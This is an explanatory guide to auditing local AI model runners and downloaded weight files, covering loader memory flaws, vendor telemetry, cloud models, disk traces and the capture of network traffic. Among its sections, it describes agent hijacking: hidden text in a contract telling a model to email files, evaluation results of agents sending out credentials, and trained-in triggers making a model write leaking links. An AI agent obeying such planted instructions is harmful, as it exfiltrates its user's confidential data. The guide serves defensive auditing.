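# Security auditing of local AI model runners and weight files

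## Local model runners, weight files and what an audit asks

A local model runner is a program that loads a language model and generates text with it on the user's own computer. llama.cpp, Ollama and LM Studio are three widely used runners. The model comes in a separate weight file, which contains several gigabytes of numbers learned in training and usually some metadata about how to use them. Many users download this file from a public site where anyone can upload. A security audit checks both the runner and the weight file for malicious code and for exfiltration, which means sending data off the machine without the user's consent.

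People run models locally mostly for privacy, cost and control. A local runner can process prompts on the user's laptop, so they need not go to a hosted provider's servers. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes* (Tokarev and Itach, 2026), a report from the security company Cyera, gives the examples of a trading firm that cannot show its strategy to an outside provider and a defense contractor barred by regulation from sending classified material off its premises.

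In a more ordinary case, a person keeps contracts and personnel files on a laptop and wants a model to summarise them and answer questions about them. Tutorials teach people how to set this up. freeCodeCamp's *Run an LLM locally to interact with your documents* shows readers how to install Ollama, pick a model that fits their hardware and build a searchable store of their own documents, and promises that they can do so "without sending a single byte to the cloud". An audit tests how far that promise holds on a particular laptop.

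### What the file holds

A weight is one learned number. Weight files group the weights into tensors, which are named arrays of numbers, and a weight file is mostly a collection of tensors. Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, which makes for files too large for many laptops. Quantization shrinks them by storing each weight with fewer bits, at some cost in accuracy. For a model with 8 billion weights at 4 bits each:

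8,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 32,000,000,000 bits = 4,000,000,000 bytes, or about 4 GB.

The same model at 16 bits would take 16 GB. Real files are a little larger than this calculation gives. *28 posts tagged “llama-cpp”*, by the programmer Simon Willison, lists Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, at 55.6 GB in full and 16.8 GB in a 4-bit version. The 4-bit version uses about 5 bits per weight because 4-bit formats also store scaling factors and keep some tensors at higher precision.

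Quantization also matters to an auditor because the people who quantize a model are often not the people who made it. The Qwen team made the model that Willison tried, but Unsloth published the 16.8 GB file. The llama.cpp *README.md* also directs users to a web tool that converts and quantizes models without any programming, so a file with a well-known model's name may come from an unknown publisher.

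Three file formats matter here. Pickle is Python's way of saving objects, and a pickle file can run code when a program loads it. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) lists pickle among the common formats for model files. Safetensors is a weight format limited to tensors and a short text header, and its designers meant it to hold no code. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp requires, stores tensors and metadata in a single file. The person with the contracts will most likely end up with a GGUF file of about 4 GB.

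### From download to answer

Between the download and the first summary of a contract, several components handle the file or the documents in turn.

1. A download manager inside the application fetches the weight file. llama.cpp's command-line tool takes files from Hugging Face, a large public site for models, unless the user points it elsewhere. Ollama has a library of its own.
2. The loader, the part of the runner that reads the weight file and places it in memory, opens the file. It reads the number of metadata entries and tensors, then the metadata, then a directory with each tensor's name, dimensions, number type and position. From these values it works out how much memory to reserve, reserves it, and copies or maps the numbers into place.
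3. The application extracts the text of a contract and adds the person's question. The runner then applies the chat template, a small program that comes with the model and turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads, including the markers that show where each turn begins.
4. The tokenizer cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number.
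5. The engine puts the numbers through the model's layers, a long series of matrix operations that engineers call the forward pass. The result is a probability for every possible next token. A sampler picks one, and the engine repeats the process with that token added.
6. The runner turns the chosen tokens back into text, and the application shows it. These are often separate programs. Ollama runs a small web server at the address 127.0.0.1, port 11434, which only programs on the same machine can reach, and a chat window can send its requests there.

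After the download, running a model locally doesn't need the internet. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* lists chatting with models, chatting with documents and running a local server as functions that work without a connection. The weights are numbers that the engine multiplies, and they cannot open a network connection by themselves, but the software around them can.

A malicious weight file can compromise the laptop as soon as the loader reads it, before the user has typed a prompt.

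### One engine under many applications

An inference engine loads the model, tokenizes the input and generates the output. Many products add a management layer, which downloads models, keeps settings and provides a graphical interface or a server. *LIMA* (Sen, Longoria and Liu), a study of security flaws in local runners, makes this distinction, treating llama.cpp as an engine and Ollama as a management layer.

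llama.cpp has become the common engine. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 with a modest aim, which Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes from the original documentation: to run a 4-bit model on a MacBook. Gerganov's company joined Hugging Face in February 2026, so the same organisation now stands behind the engine and behind the site from which the engine downloads models by default. Tokarev and Itach count hundreds of smaller projects that use llama.cpp, besides the applications in the table.

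| Program | What it is | Engine | Source code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| llama.cpp | engine, with command-line tools and a server | itself | open |
| Ollama | model manager and local server | llama.cpp, MLX | open |
| GPT4All | desktop application | llama.cpp | open |
| Jan | desktop application | llama.cpp | open |
| LM Studio | desktop application | llama.cpp, MLX | closed |

Ollama has run GGUF files through llama.cpp since version 0.30, which it announced in *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026). On a Mac, it runs safetensors models through MLX, Apple's machine-learning library for its own chips, according to InsiderLLM's *Ollama quietly changed how your Mac runs models* (2026). LM Studio also ships both engines, as OpenAI's *How to run gpt-oss locally with LM Studio* explains. The file's format determines which code reads it, so a review that finds no problems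 in llama.cpp is no evidence about the security of a model that runs through MLX.

An application like Ollama includes its own copy of the engine, so a fix in llama.cpp protects Ollama users only after Ollama ships a release with that fix. Ollama updates often, and Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists a move to llama.cpp build b12257 in November 2026.

An auditor can read an open program's document-handling code, but not LM Studio's. LM Studio's terms of service (LM Studio, 2026) describe the source code as a trade secret and forbid reverse engineering except where the law expressly permits it. The llama.cpp engine inside is open to inspection, but the application around it, which opens the documents and connects to the vendor's servers, is not. The auditor can only observe how the application behaves and rely on the vendor's statements about it.

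### Memory errors, CVEs and severity scores

Most of the serious flaws in llama.cpp are memory errors, which are bugs that make a program read or write memory it should not. It is a C and C++ program, and in those languages programmers reserve and release memory by hand. Three kinds of memory error come up repeatedly.

- An out-of-bounds read happens when a program reads past the end of a block of memory. It may return whatever lies next to the block, which can include private data.
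- A heap overflow happens when a program writes past the end of a block in the heap, the region from which it requests memory as it runs. The write damages neighbouring data, and a skilled attacker can sometimes turn the damage into control of the program.
- A use-after-free happens when a program releases a block and then goes on using it. If something else has filled the space in the meantime, the program works on foreign data as if it were its own.

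A weight file can cause memory errors because the loader relies on numbers inside the file. If the loader does not compare the tensor size given in the header with the real length of the file, it can read past the end of the data, or reserve too little memory and write past the end of it. A safer programming language makes the result less severe but does not remove the mistake. Sen and colleagues found that the same header fields that cause heap overflows in llama.cpp cause crashes in Ollama, whose own code is in Go, a language that checks memory accesses.

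An attacker can also exploit a runner through its input text. OSV's *CVE-2025-52566*, a record in a public database of flaws in open-source software, describes a heap overflow in llama.cpp's tokenizer that carefully crafted text could trigger. The developers fixed it in build b5721. If the person with the contracts was running an older build, a document from a hostile counterparty could have triggered the overflow.

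The label in that record is a CVE, a public identifier for one known security flaw. Many CVEs have a CVSS score, a severity rating from 0 to 10. Analysts compute it from the answers to a fixed set of questions, such as whether an attack can come over a network, whether it needs the victim to do something, and how badly it harms the secrecy, integrity or availability of data. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical.

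Severity scores need careful reading. OSV's *CVE-2026-52131* (2026) rates a flaw in llama.cpp's GGUF reader at 7.5, but the rating doesn't fit the description well. The entry describes a failed internal check, which would normally just stop the program, yet the rating is based on serious harm to confidentiality and none to availability. Tokarev and Itach report two use-after-free flaws in llama.cpp's server that score 9.2 under the current version of CVSS and 8.1 under the previous one. Both depend on an option that unloads the model when the server is idle, so a laptop that never runs the server with that option is not exposed to them, despite the high scores.

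A short list of CVEs is also weak evidence of safety. Tokarev and Itach could not finish disclosing their ten findings to llama.cpp's maintainers and obtained the CVE identifiers through another company, VulnCheck. When they checked again on 1 June 2026, five of the ten flaws were still open. The maintainers describe themselves in llama.cpp's *Security Policy* as volunteers who work on a reasonable-effort basis, and ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw before anyone discloses it publicly.

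### Four adversaries

"It runs locally" means that the forward pass happens on the user's own machine. If this is true, no hosted provider receives the contracts, which removes one large exposure. Four questions remain, each involving a different adversary: what the file can do to the laptop, whether the program is genuine, who can connect to it, and what data it sends to its developer.

The publisher of a malicious file uploads it to a public site and waits for people to load it. The file may contain code that runs on loading, as a pickle can, or header values that exploit a flaw in the loader. It may also contain a doctored chat template or a trained-in trigger, a behaviour hidden in the weights that appears only on certain inputs. The audit question is whether the file can run code on the laptop or make the model behave in ways its user does not expect. Running the model locally makes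 part of this problem worse, because a bad file can damage the laptop that holds the personnel files rather than a hosted provider's machine.

Sen and colleagues collected 60 published flaws in llama.cpp, Ollama and two other runners and found that a crafted model file triggers 42% of them while the model loads. This shows that attackers can exploit the loader, but the percentage partly reflects where researchers looked, and it does not measure how many files on Hugging Face are hostile. llama.cpp's maintainers advise users to run every untrusted model in a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, and write that no reliable method exists for detecting malicious models.

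Someone may instead tamper with the program. The attacker could add hostile code to the source, replace an installer on a download page or take over an update. Ollama downloads its updates automatically on macOS and Windows, and its Linux instructions tell users to download a script from the company's site and run it immediately, so users rely on that channel for every new version. A tampered runner could do all its inference locally and produce good summaries while sending a copy of each contract to a stranger. The auditor therefore asks whether the program on this laptop is the one its developers meant to ship, and whether their code is free of anything hostile.

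An outsider who can reach the runner over a network can send it requests even if the weight file and the program are both sound. Ollama's default address keeps other machines out, but one setting opens the server to the network, and people change it to use the model from a second device. Tokarev and Itach note that llama.cpp's server doesn't ask for a password by default. The computation still happens on the laptop, but the requests may come from somewhere else, so the auditor has to find out who besides the user can send them.

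The vendor is a milder adversary, and perhaps the likeliest to matter, because nobody has to break in. It may simply collect more than the user expects. In Ollama's *Privacy Policy* (2026) the company states that it does not collect prompts or responses from local use, but that it may collect the app version, request counts, IP address and metadata about model downloads. In its own policy LM Studio (2026) writes that the application includes no telemetry, the usual word for usage data that a program reports to its maker. The same policy describes update checks that send the app version, operating system and IP address, partly so that the company can learn what software and hardware its users have. Many people would call that telemetry. The audit question is: *what does the program send to its maker, when, and do any of its features send the documents themselves?*

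That last question has become harder to answer from a product's name or reputation. Ollama offers cloud models and web search alongside its local models, with a setting that turns both off. In July 2026, LM Studio launched a second application, an agent named Bionic that can use a model on the laptop or one in the company's cloud. Version 1.2.4, from 3 December 2026, can also connect to Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, according to TecnoAndroid's *LM Studio Bionic si collega a Gmail, Google Calendar e Drive*. It can send mail and share files on the user's behalf. A person could run Bionic with a local model and still have an application on the laptop with permission to send a contract to someone else.

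## What can leave the machine, and by what route

An application with permission to send mail can leak a contract. It is less obvious whether the model itself can, and much of the public worry about downloaded models concerns the weights, not the software around them.

### Why weights alone cannot transmit

The argument that they cannot has five steps.

1. Weights are numbers, and the forward pass is arithmetic on them.
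2. Different weights give different results, but the instructions that the processor carries out come from the engine. In some models the results also determine which tensors the engine uses next, and even then it only picks among operations that its developers wrote.
3. To open a file or a network connection, a program has to ask the operating system. Nothing in the arithmetic turns the value of a weight into such a request.
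4. What the user gets is text, and a summary of a contract on the screen is still on the laptop.
5. The contract can therefore leave only if something else acts, such as a program that sends it or an outsider who reads it from the machine.

Step 2 holds only if the engine works as its developers intended. A crafted file can cause a memory error, and then the attacker's instructions may run in place of the engine's. The argument also covers only the tensors, not a chat template or the code in a pickle file, so it doesn't show that the whole download is safe.

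### Models from a distrusted country

People often fear that a model from a country or company they distrust will send data back to it, even when the model runs locally. ITPro's *Should businesses consider using Chinese AI models?* mentions critics who think Chinese models could serve as a "backdoor" for China's intelligence services.

Some of the fear about data leaving the machine goes back to DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States in early 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers had found heavily disguised code in the chatbot's web login page, with connections to computers owned by China Mobile, a state-owned company that the US has barred from operating there. Someone who downloads DeepSeek's weights and runs them in llama.cpp does not load that page or its code.

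As Christakis notes in *DeepSeek and the China data question*, DeepSeek openly states in its privacy policy that its hosted service sends data to China, and the security company Wiz found a publicly accessible DeepSeek database with over a million lines of chat histories and API secrets. Running a copy of the model on one's own hardware avoids both problems. Ferrari (2026), in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*, lists government actions by Germany, Italy, Australia and several US agencies, all against the app or the hosted service. The China expert Samm Sacks, quoted in Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, says the question is "who owns and operates" the server. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a US congressional commission that even major American firms use Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of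 sending sensitive data to OpenAI, Anthropic or Alphabet.

A Chinese model and an American one, both in GGUF format, run through the same llama.cpp code on the laptop with the contracts. If the laptop contacts an unfamiliar server while the Chinese model is answering, the cause is the runner, the application around it, or code that the model file caused to run. The auditor can repeat the test with another model and compare the captured traffic.

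Ferrari's statement that open models on the user's own hardware "do not send anything anywhere" is true of the weights, but too broad for models that come with Python code from the publisher. The user's software runs this code if a setting called `trust_remote_code` is on, and the code could then open a connection from the user's machine. Christakis cites a warning from the security company HiddenLayer that DeepSeek's official configuration requires this setting. llama.cpp does not run such code when it loads a GGUF file.

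Altered copies of a model are more likely to cause trouble than the original. Christakis reports that the company Protect AI found no vulnerabilities in the official DeepSeek-R1 weights, but found modified versions that could run arbitrary code when loaded. A search for "deepseek-r1" on Hugging Face returned over 1,000 derivative models. The person with the contracts therefore has more reason to ask who uploaded their copy than which country the model was trained in.

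The maker's influence on a model's answers remains after the download. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's weights on its own machines. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. This bias may slant a summary of the contract, but it doesn't send the contract off the machine.

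### The routes

The table lists the components and people that could move data off the laptop.

| Route | What could leak | What must be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model search and download | search terms, model names, IP address | the user searches or downloads inside the application |
| Update check | app version, operating system, IP address | the updater is on and the laptop is online |
| Telemetry | app version, request counts, other usage data | the vendor has built it in and the user has not blocked it |
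| Cloud model or web search | the prompt, with any contract text in it | cloud features are on, the user has an account, and the user or a program selects the feature |
| The chat application's own services | chat history, single prompts | synchronisation is on, or a tool runs on the vendor's servers |
| Outsider on the network | prompts, answers, sometimes other data in memory | the outsider can reach the server, and it has no password or has a flaw |
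| Hostile program on the laptop | answers, in some attacks prompts too | the program already runs there |
| Hostile weight file | every file that the user's account can open | the file exploits a loader flaw or its format can run code, and no sandbox contains it |
| Output that something acts on | anything in the prompt or within reach of the model's tools | an application runs tools or loads remote images, or the user follows a link or runs a command |
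| Traces on disk | prompts, answers, text of documents | someone obtains the disk, a backup or access to the user's account |

Only some of these routes need an attacker. Searches, updates, telemetry and cloud features are part of the product, so the vendor's statements about them are the place to start.

### What the vendors say they receive

LM Studio's documentation lists five operations that need a connection: searching for models, downloading them, refreshing the catalogue, fetching runtimes and checking for application updates. Runtimes are separately packaged engines such as llama.cpp. The application checks for updates when it opens.

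LM Studio says in its privacy policy, last updated on 19 October 2026, that it receives anonymised search queries and uses them to measure which searches and models are popular. Some of these requests go to Hugging Face, which then also sees the user's IP address. LM Studio states that messages, chat histories and documents never leave the machine when the user runs a downloaded model.

The two pages differ slightly because the policy's summary doesn't mention the check for new runtimes. It lists searches, downloads and update checks as the only occasions on which the company learns anything about local use, and the company probably counts the runtime check as an update check. An auditor who sees an extra connection should consider this check before suspecting a leak. A cautious user can avoid the search and download requests by getting the GGUF file another way, even on another computer,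 and adding it to LM Studio by hand.

Ollama is just as firm in its privacy policy and *FAQ* that it does not see local prompts, but it is less clear about usage data. The policy says Ollama may collect "request counts" but does not specify whether these include requests to local models. From such a count, the company could tell how heavily someone used the program but would learn nothing about the contracts. The policy also has no separate entry for update checks, although each automatic update reveals an IP address.

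LM Studio promises no telemetry in local use, while Ollama makes a weaker promise that does not rule it out. Ollama's promise is easier to check, however, because anyone can read the code that would count usage.

Both companies also offer cloud features, which their assurances about local use do not cover. LM Studio's cloud services apply only if the user buys and chooses to use them. The prompt and any attached files then go to the company and to the providers that run models and searches for it. LM Studio says that everyone involved works under "Zero Data Retention or substantially equivalent terms", and that nobody keeps the request after answering it.

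Such a promise is about storage, and it has some value. Ferrari describes a case in which a US judge ordered OpenAI in January 2026 to hand over 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations, which was possible because OpenAI had them on its servers. But a person who has agreed to keep a contract confidential may break that agreement merely by sending the contract, however briefly the recipient holds it.

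### Cloud models behind a local address

Ollama's cloud models are easy to mistake for local ones. Ollama's *Cloud models* (2025), which introduced them, says they "behave like regular models". The same commands list, run and copy both kinds, and programs can use both through Ollama's usual address on the laptop. In the list of installed models, a cloud model has a dash in place of a file size and "cloud" at the end of its name, as in `gpt-oss:120b-cloud`.

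This last feature matters most for an audit. If the chosen model is a cloud model, the contract will reach Ollama's servers even if the chat window sends its requests only to 127.0.0.1. The chat window's own traffic looks entirely local because the Ollama program makes the outgoing connection.

A blog post, datawookie.dev's *Ollama Cloud* (2026), shows how natural this feels. It opens with "I just ran a 120 B model from my laptop", and the laptop had no GPU for the job and had made no large download. The size alone gives the remote model away:

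120,000,000,000 × 4 bits = 480,000,000,000 bits = 60,000,000,000 bytes, or about 60 GB.

If a laptop with 16 GB of memory answers fluently with a model of that size, the model is almost certainly running somewhere else.

Prompts can reach Ollama's cloud models only if the user has an Ollama account. Ollama states in *Cloud* that it runs these models on its cloud service and does not train on the prompts. Its statements about retention vary in strength. The 2025 announcement says that its cloud does not retain data, and the FAQ says that Ollama does not store or log the content. In the privacy policy, Ollama promises not to store content longer than the request requires, but it also mentions measures "designed to minimize retention", which is weaker. The policy also lists "model inference providers" among the third parties Ollama may share information with, so a contract in a prompt could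 pass through another company's machines.

To turn off cloud models and web search, the user adds this setting to the file `~/.ollama/server.json` and restarts Ollama:

```json
{
  "disable_ollama_cloud": true
}
```

Setting the environment variable `OLLAMA_NO_CLOUD=1` has the same effect. According to the developers' note on the change, *add ability to disable cloud*, attempts to run a cloud model then fail, and the desktop application has a "Cloud" toggle for the same purpose.

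The variable that disables Ollama's cloud features is easy to set in the wrong place. For the macOS application, it has to be set with the `launchctl` command, and on Linux it belongs in the background service's configuration. The standard Linux installation also runs Ollama under its own account, so a settings file in the user's home folder may have no effect. The user can confirm that the setting worked by looking for the line `Ollama cloud disabled: true` in Ollama's log. The setting does not stop model downloads, and Ollama doesn't list updates among the things it turns off.

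A separate chat application can add further routes. Raycast, a launcher with a built-in AI chat, can use models that run in Ollama. Raycast's *Local Models* says that the company receives "Almost nothing", which is closer to the truth than its earlier promise that "nothing leaves your machine". Some tools, such as image generation, run on Raycast's servers, which also store the chat history if the user has turned on Cloud Sync. If the user connects Raycast to an Ollama server on another computer, the prompts travel to that computer.

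### Someone who reads from the runner

An outsider can also take data that the software was not designed to send. If the runner's server accepts connections from other machines, an outsider may be able to use it or exploit a flaw in it, such as Bleeding Llama in Ollama. Any program on the laptop can normally send prompts to Ollama's local server.

A hostile program on the same machine may be able to reconstruct the model's answers by observing the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that the machine's programs share. Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) did this in *Detokenization Leaks*. The runner turns each token's number back into text by looking it up in a table. Different tokens are in different parts of the table, so each lookup affects the cache slightly differently.

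The spying program watches the shared tokenizer code to learn when a lookup happens, then measures which parts of the cache have changed. The measurements are noisy and several tokens can leave the same pattern, so the researchers grouped similar patterns and trained a language model to turn the sequence of groups into plausible text. They tested the method on a laptop and a desktop, with two inference frameworks and two models, and on OpenClaw, a popular agent program. The method recovered the meaning of the answers, though not necessarily every word. An earlier study, *I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), found cache leaks that exposed the user's input as well as the output.

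Several things must be true for the newer attack to work.

- The spying program already runs on the laptop, though it needs no administrator rights.
- The processor runs two threads on each core, and the spying program gets the thread next to the runner's. Many Intel processors work this way, but Apple's laptop chips do not.
- The runner stays loaded long enough for the spying program to learn its patterns, which it does by sending prompts of its own.
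- The runner uses its tokenizer code from a shared library, which is common.

This is a minor risk for the person with the contracts, because a hostile program under the same user account can usually open them directly. The cache attack helps a hostile program when it cannot read the files, for example on a workstation that several people share or when the operating system restricts the program's access. Turning off the second thread would block the attack, but Weiss and colleagues report that this reduces performance by 25% to 35%, which is a large loss on a laptop with one user.

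### Files that run code

A weight file that exploits the loader gives an attacker much wider access. The attacker's code runs with the runner's permissions, so it can usually read the personnel files directly and open its own network connection.

An audit has to include every file that came with the model, not only the multi-gigabyte weight file, because small files can also run code. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's Python library for running models, that let a malicious configuration file do this.

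### Output that something acts on

A model's answer can expose the contracts only if software or a person acts on it, not merely by appearing on the screen.

The clearest case is an agent, a program that lets a model use tools, for example to read mail, open web pages or run commands. NIST, the US standards institute to which CAISI belongs, calls it agent hijacking when someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. For example, a counterparty could add a line of white text to a contract, telling the model to email the other files in the folder to a certain address. If the application can only display text, the worst result is a bad summary, but if the model can send mail, it may send the files with the user's own permissions.

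In CAISI's simulated tests, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents running on leading US models. Some hijacked agents sent out login credentials. According to Christakis, the DeepSeek agents attempted this in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the US models. The choice of model therefore affects the risk, but agents running on the US models also sometimes followed the instructions.

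These results are from 2025, and newer models may do better. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model appeared potentially more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. None of these figures gives the rate for a small quantized model on a laptop, and it isn't safe to assume that rate is low.

A single command can turn a runner into an agent. Ollama documents `ollama launch claude`, which starts Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with a local or cloud model from Ollama. Someone who tested the laptop when it only summarised documents would have to test it again after that.

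Links and images can leak data without any tool. A web address can contain text, and whoever runs the server at that address receives the text when a program requests the address. The user has to click a link to send the request, but a chat window that loads remote images sends it as soon as the answer appears. A hidden instruction in a document or a trigger trained into the model could make the model write such an address. Neither route works if the application does not load remote images and the user does not click the link.

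Data can also leave the machine through a command the user runs. A person who asks for help with a folder of contracts may get a command to paste into a terminal, where it runs with all of that person's permissions. Confidential reading is safest in an application with no tools and no remote images, and when the user doesn't run commands they can't read.

### Traces on disk

Runners also leave copies of the user's work on the laptop. For *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, Murtuza (2026) installed Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on clean Windows and Linux systems, entered ten prompts in each, shut the machines down and searched the disks.

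LM Studio left the most recoverable data. Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and their answers, with the time and the model used, from readable files in the folder `~/.lmstudio/conversations`. From Ollama's history file, Murtuza recovered every prompt typed at the command line, but no answers and no prompts from other programs. The file holds the last 100 lines typed by default, and the University of British Columbia warns its users about it. llama.cpp left prompts only in the terminal's own history, when the user had typed them as part of the command, and left none in its interactive mode.

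Local model runners can also keep a user's text outside the chat history. When a user chats with a file in LM Studio, it caches the extracted text and may keep a copy of the file itself. Murtuza found that both can outlast the original document, and that uploaded files can outlast the chat. With detailed logging on, Ollama's server log may also contain full prompts and answers. Murtuza tested versions from August 2025, so folder names may have changed since.

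None of this leaves the laptop unless somebody steals the machine, malware copies the folder, or a backup service uploads the user's home directory every night. Disk encryption helps against a thief who finds the laptop switched off, but not against malware or the backup. The person with the contracts should exclude the runner's folders from online backups and, when the work is finished, delete the chat histories and document caches as well as the contracts.

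## Watching and blocking a runner's network traffic

The auditor can use the vendors' statements to list the expected connections, then capture the laptop's traffic to check for others. The person with the contracts should run this test on invented documents, because the capture may store whatever the runner sends. A good test file contains one distinctive fact, such as the made-up office hours in the offline guide for Open WebUI, a browser-based chat interface that many people use with Ollama. If the model can answer a question about that fact, the software under test has processed the document.

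### The procedure

1. Record a baseline. Before installing the runner, close the browser and capture an hour of traffic. The laptop will still contact servers for system updates, the time and file synchronisation.
2. Start a tool that lists open connections by process, and leave it running through the next two steps.
3. Capture packets and DNS queries (the lookups that turn a server's name into a numeric address) through installation, start-up, a model download, a long chat, more than an hour of idle time and shutdown. Write down the time of each step.
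4. Repeat the start-up, the chat and the idle time with the network off.
5. Explain every destination that the baseline does not account for.

For the second step, NetworkChuck's *Monitor Network Connections* gives this command for Mac and Linux, along with a version that repeats it every two seconds:

```shell
lsof -i -P -n | grep ollama
```

On Linux the command needs `sudo` because Ollama normally runs under its own account. It also searches by name, so it misses a chat window or helper program with a different name.

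Repeated snapshots also miss short connections that open and close between them. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested a detector for AI agents on a Windows workstation, and only about one scan in three detected an agent that connected intermittently. A tool that logs each connection as it happens avoids this problem. On a Mac, Little Snitch Mini records which servers each application contacts and can block those connections, according to Objective Development's *Little Snitch Mini Help*.

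Wireshark and tcpdump, two free capture programs, record every packet on a network interface rather than those of a single process, so the runner's packets arrive mixed with those of every other program. *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* describes this problem on Linux, and the second part of that series solves it with a network namespace, a separate copy of the system's network functions. The auditor starts only the runner inside the namespace and connects the namespace to the outside by one virtual cable, so every packet on that cable comes from the runner or something it started.

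With Ollama, the server has to be inside the namespace, because the command-line program only passes requests to it. The chat program has to be inside too, because each namespace has its own 127.0.0.1. Any program can list its network interfaces and find an unusual one, so the claim that a program cannot detect this arrangement is too strong.

The idle time matters because some connections run on a timer. A 2024 version of Ollama's source code on pkg.go.dev sets 60 minutes between update checks. A ten-minute capture started at a random moment would have had only a one-in-six chance of catching a check. *AVP-Inspect* (2026), a privacy study of applications for Apple's Vision Pro headset, tracked how many new requests appeared over 60-minute sessions. The same count is useful here because if new destinations are still appearing at the end of the hour, the capture was too short.

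For the fourth step, turning off Wi-Fi shows which functions work without a connection. It doesn't reliably show what the runner would have sent, because a program may detect that there is no network and not try to send anything. Mertens (2025), in *Sinkholing Suspicious Scripts or Executables on Linux*, suggests routing a suspicious program's traffic to a sinkhole, a machine that receives it in place of the real destination. The network then appears to work, so the auditor can see what the program tries to reach.

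### Explaining every destination

The result should be a table with a row for each destination, listing its name, the process that contacted it, the time, the bytes sent and received, and the cause. *AVP-Inspect* classifies a destination as first-party if it matches the application's own domain, a domain in the application's privacy declaration, or the domain that hosts its privacy policy. All other destinations are initially classified as third-party. For LM Studio, `lmstudio.ai` is first-party and `huggingface.co` is third-party, although both are expected. This rule only identifies who receives the data, so private data such as a contract can still be sent to a first-party server.

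DNS records help fill in the names in the table. On Windows, Microsoft's free logging tool Sysmon can record each lookup with the program that made it. Splunk's *Local LLM Framework DNS Query* searches these records for 17 name patterns, such as `huggingface` and `ollama`, to find local runners on company computers. It ignores lookups of `ollama.com` by Ollama and of `lmstudio.ai` by LM Studio. An auditor needs a search that removes the known names and shows the rest, because a thief's server won't be on a list of known names.

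An auditor has to record domain names when the connection is made, because many services share the same content-delivery networks and an IP address alone may belong to thousands of unrelated sites. Canale and Soulis could identify connections to such services only while the name was still in the Windows DNS cache, where it stayed for one to five minutes.

In a 2024 GitHub discussion, an Open WebUI user reported a connection to an unfamiliar address. The developers replied that the program made no external connections while running and invited users to check ("Don't trust our word for it"). They guessed that one of the program's dependencies was responsible.

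They were right about the libraries. Another user traced each connection. Chroma, the database that stores searchable pieces of documents, was sending telemetry. LiteLLM, a library for talking to many model providers, downloaded a list of model prices. Other connections fetched speech and document-search models from Hugging Face. One address led only to Amazon's content-delivery network, and a participant guessed that Hugging Face was behind it.

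Nobody in the discussion found that a prompt had been stolen, and the user who traced the connections considered them all legitimate. But the developers' statement was wrong, even though they probably believed it. A vendor's honest promise about its own code may not hold for the libraries inside the product. The discussion led to changes that turned off some of these connections.

Other reports provide less evidence. *Ollama Enshittification* (2025), a critical blog post, mentions users who saw outgoing traffic from Ollama during supposedly local work, which the maintainers attributed to update checks. An auditor can test this explanation on a Mac by running the stand-alone Ollama program, which a maintainer said on GitHub in 2024 has no update logic. If the traffic continues, update checks don't fully explain it. A user of Cherry Studio 1.8.4, a desktop chat application, reported that it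 contacted `analytics.cherry-ai.com` even though they had never turned analytics on, according to a copy of the report on Good First Issue. The address suggests an analytics server but doesn't show what data it received.

There seems to be no published traffic capture of Ollama, LM Studio or llama.cpp that lists destinations and volumes for a stated version. Murtuza came closest, running Wireshark alongside disk searches in August 2025 on virtual machines with Ollama 0.11.8, LM Studio 0.3.24 and llama.cpp build b6316, but the paper gives no traffic results. Chan's *Local AI Privacy Audit* compares eight local AI tools, but only from policies and documentation. Chan's claim that llama.cpp makes no connections except to fetch a model is easy to test, but users will have to test it on their own laptops.

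### What encryption hides

Most of the captured traffic will be encrypted with TLS, the protocol behind HTTPS. TLS hides the page or function requested, the headers and the content. It usually leaves the server's name readable at the start of the connection, and an ordinary DNS query also reveals it. Newer extensions can encrypt both, in which case the auditor sees the server's IP address but not its name. The timing and approximate size of each message are always visible.

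A local intercepting proxy helps when you know where the traffic is going but not what it contains. For example, a runner may contact `ollama.com` to check for updates or to send a prompt to a cloud model, and you can't tell which from the domain name alone.

1. The runner tries to connect to the server and reaches the proxy.
2. The proxy presents a certificate for that server, which it has just made itself.
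3. The runner accepts the certificate only if the user has told the system or the program to trust the proxy.
4. The proxy decrypts the request, records it, and sends it to the real server over a second encrypted connection.

The free program mitmproxy can do this for a single named process on Windows, macOS and Linux, according to mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes*. The fourth part of *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic* uses such a proxy to distinguish requests that carried prompts to Anthropic from usage metrics that went to Datadog, a monitoring company. The transcript of the traffic also contained the user's access token in readable form, so an auditor should delete such transcripts after use.

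Claude Code runs on Node.js, which can trust an extra certificate for one process only. Programs written in Go, such as Ollama, generally use the system's certificates. Ollama's documentation for company networks describes setting `HTTPS_PROXY` and installing the proxy's certificate system-wide. An auditor can use the same setup but should remove the certificate afterwards, because anyone who obtained the proxy's private key could impersonate websites to that laptop.

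Some programs use certificate pinning, which means they accept only particular certificates and reject the proxy's. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* notes that reading their traffic requires modifying the program. Pinning also protects against real attackers, so a rejected certificate is not a sign of malice. A proxy also reveals little if the program itself encrypts the data before sending it.

### Volume: a document and a key

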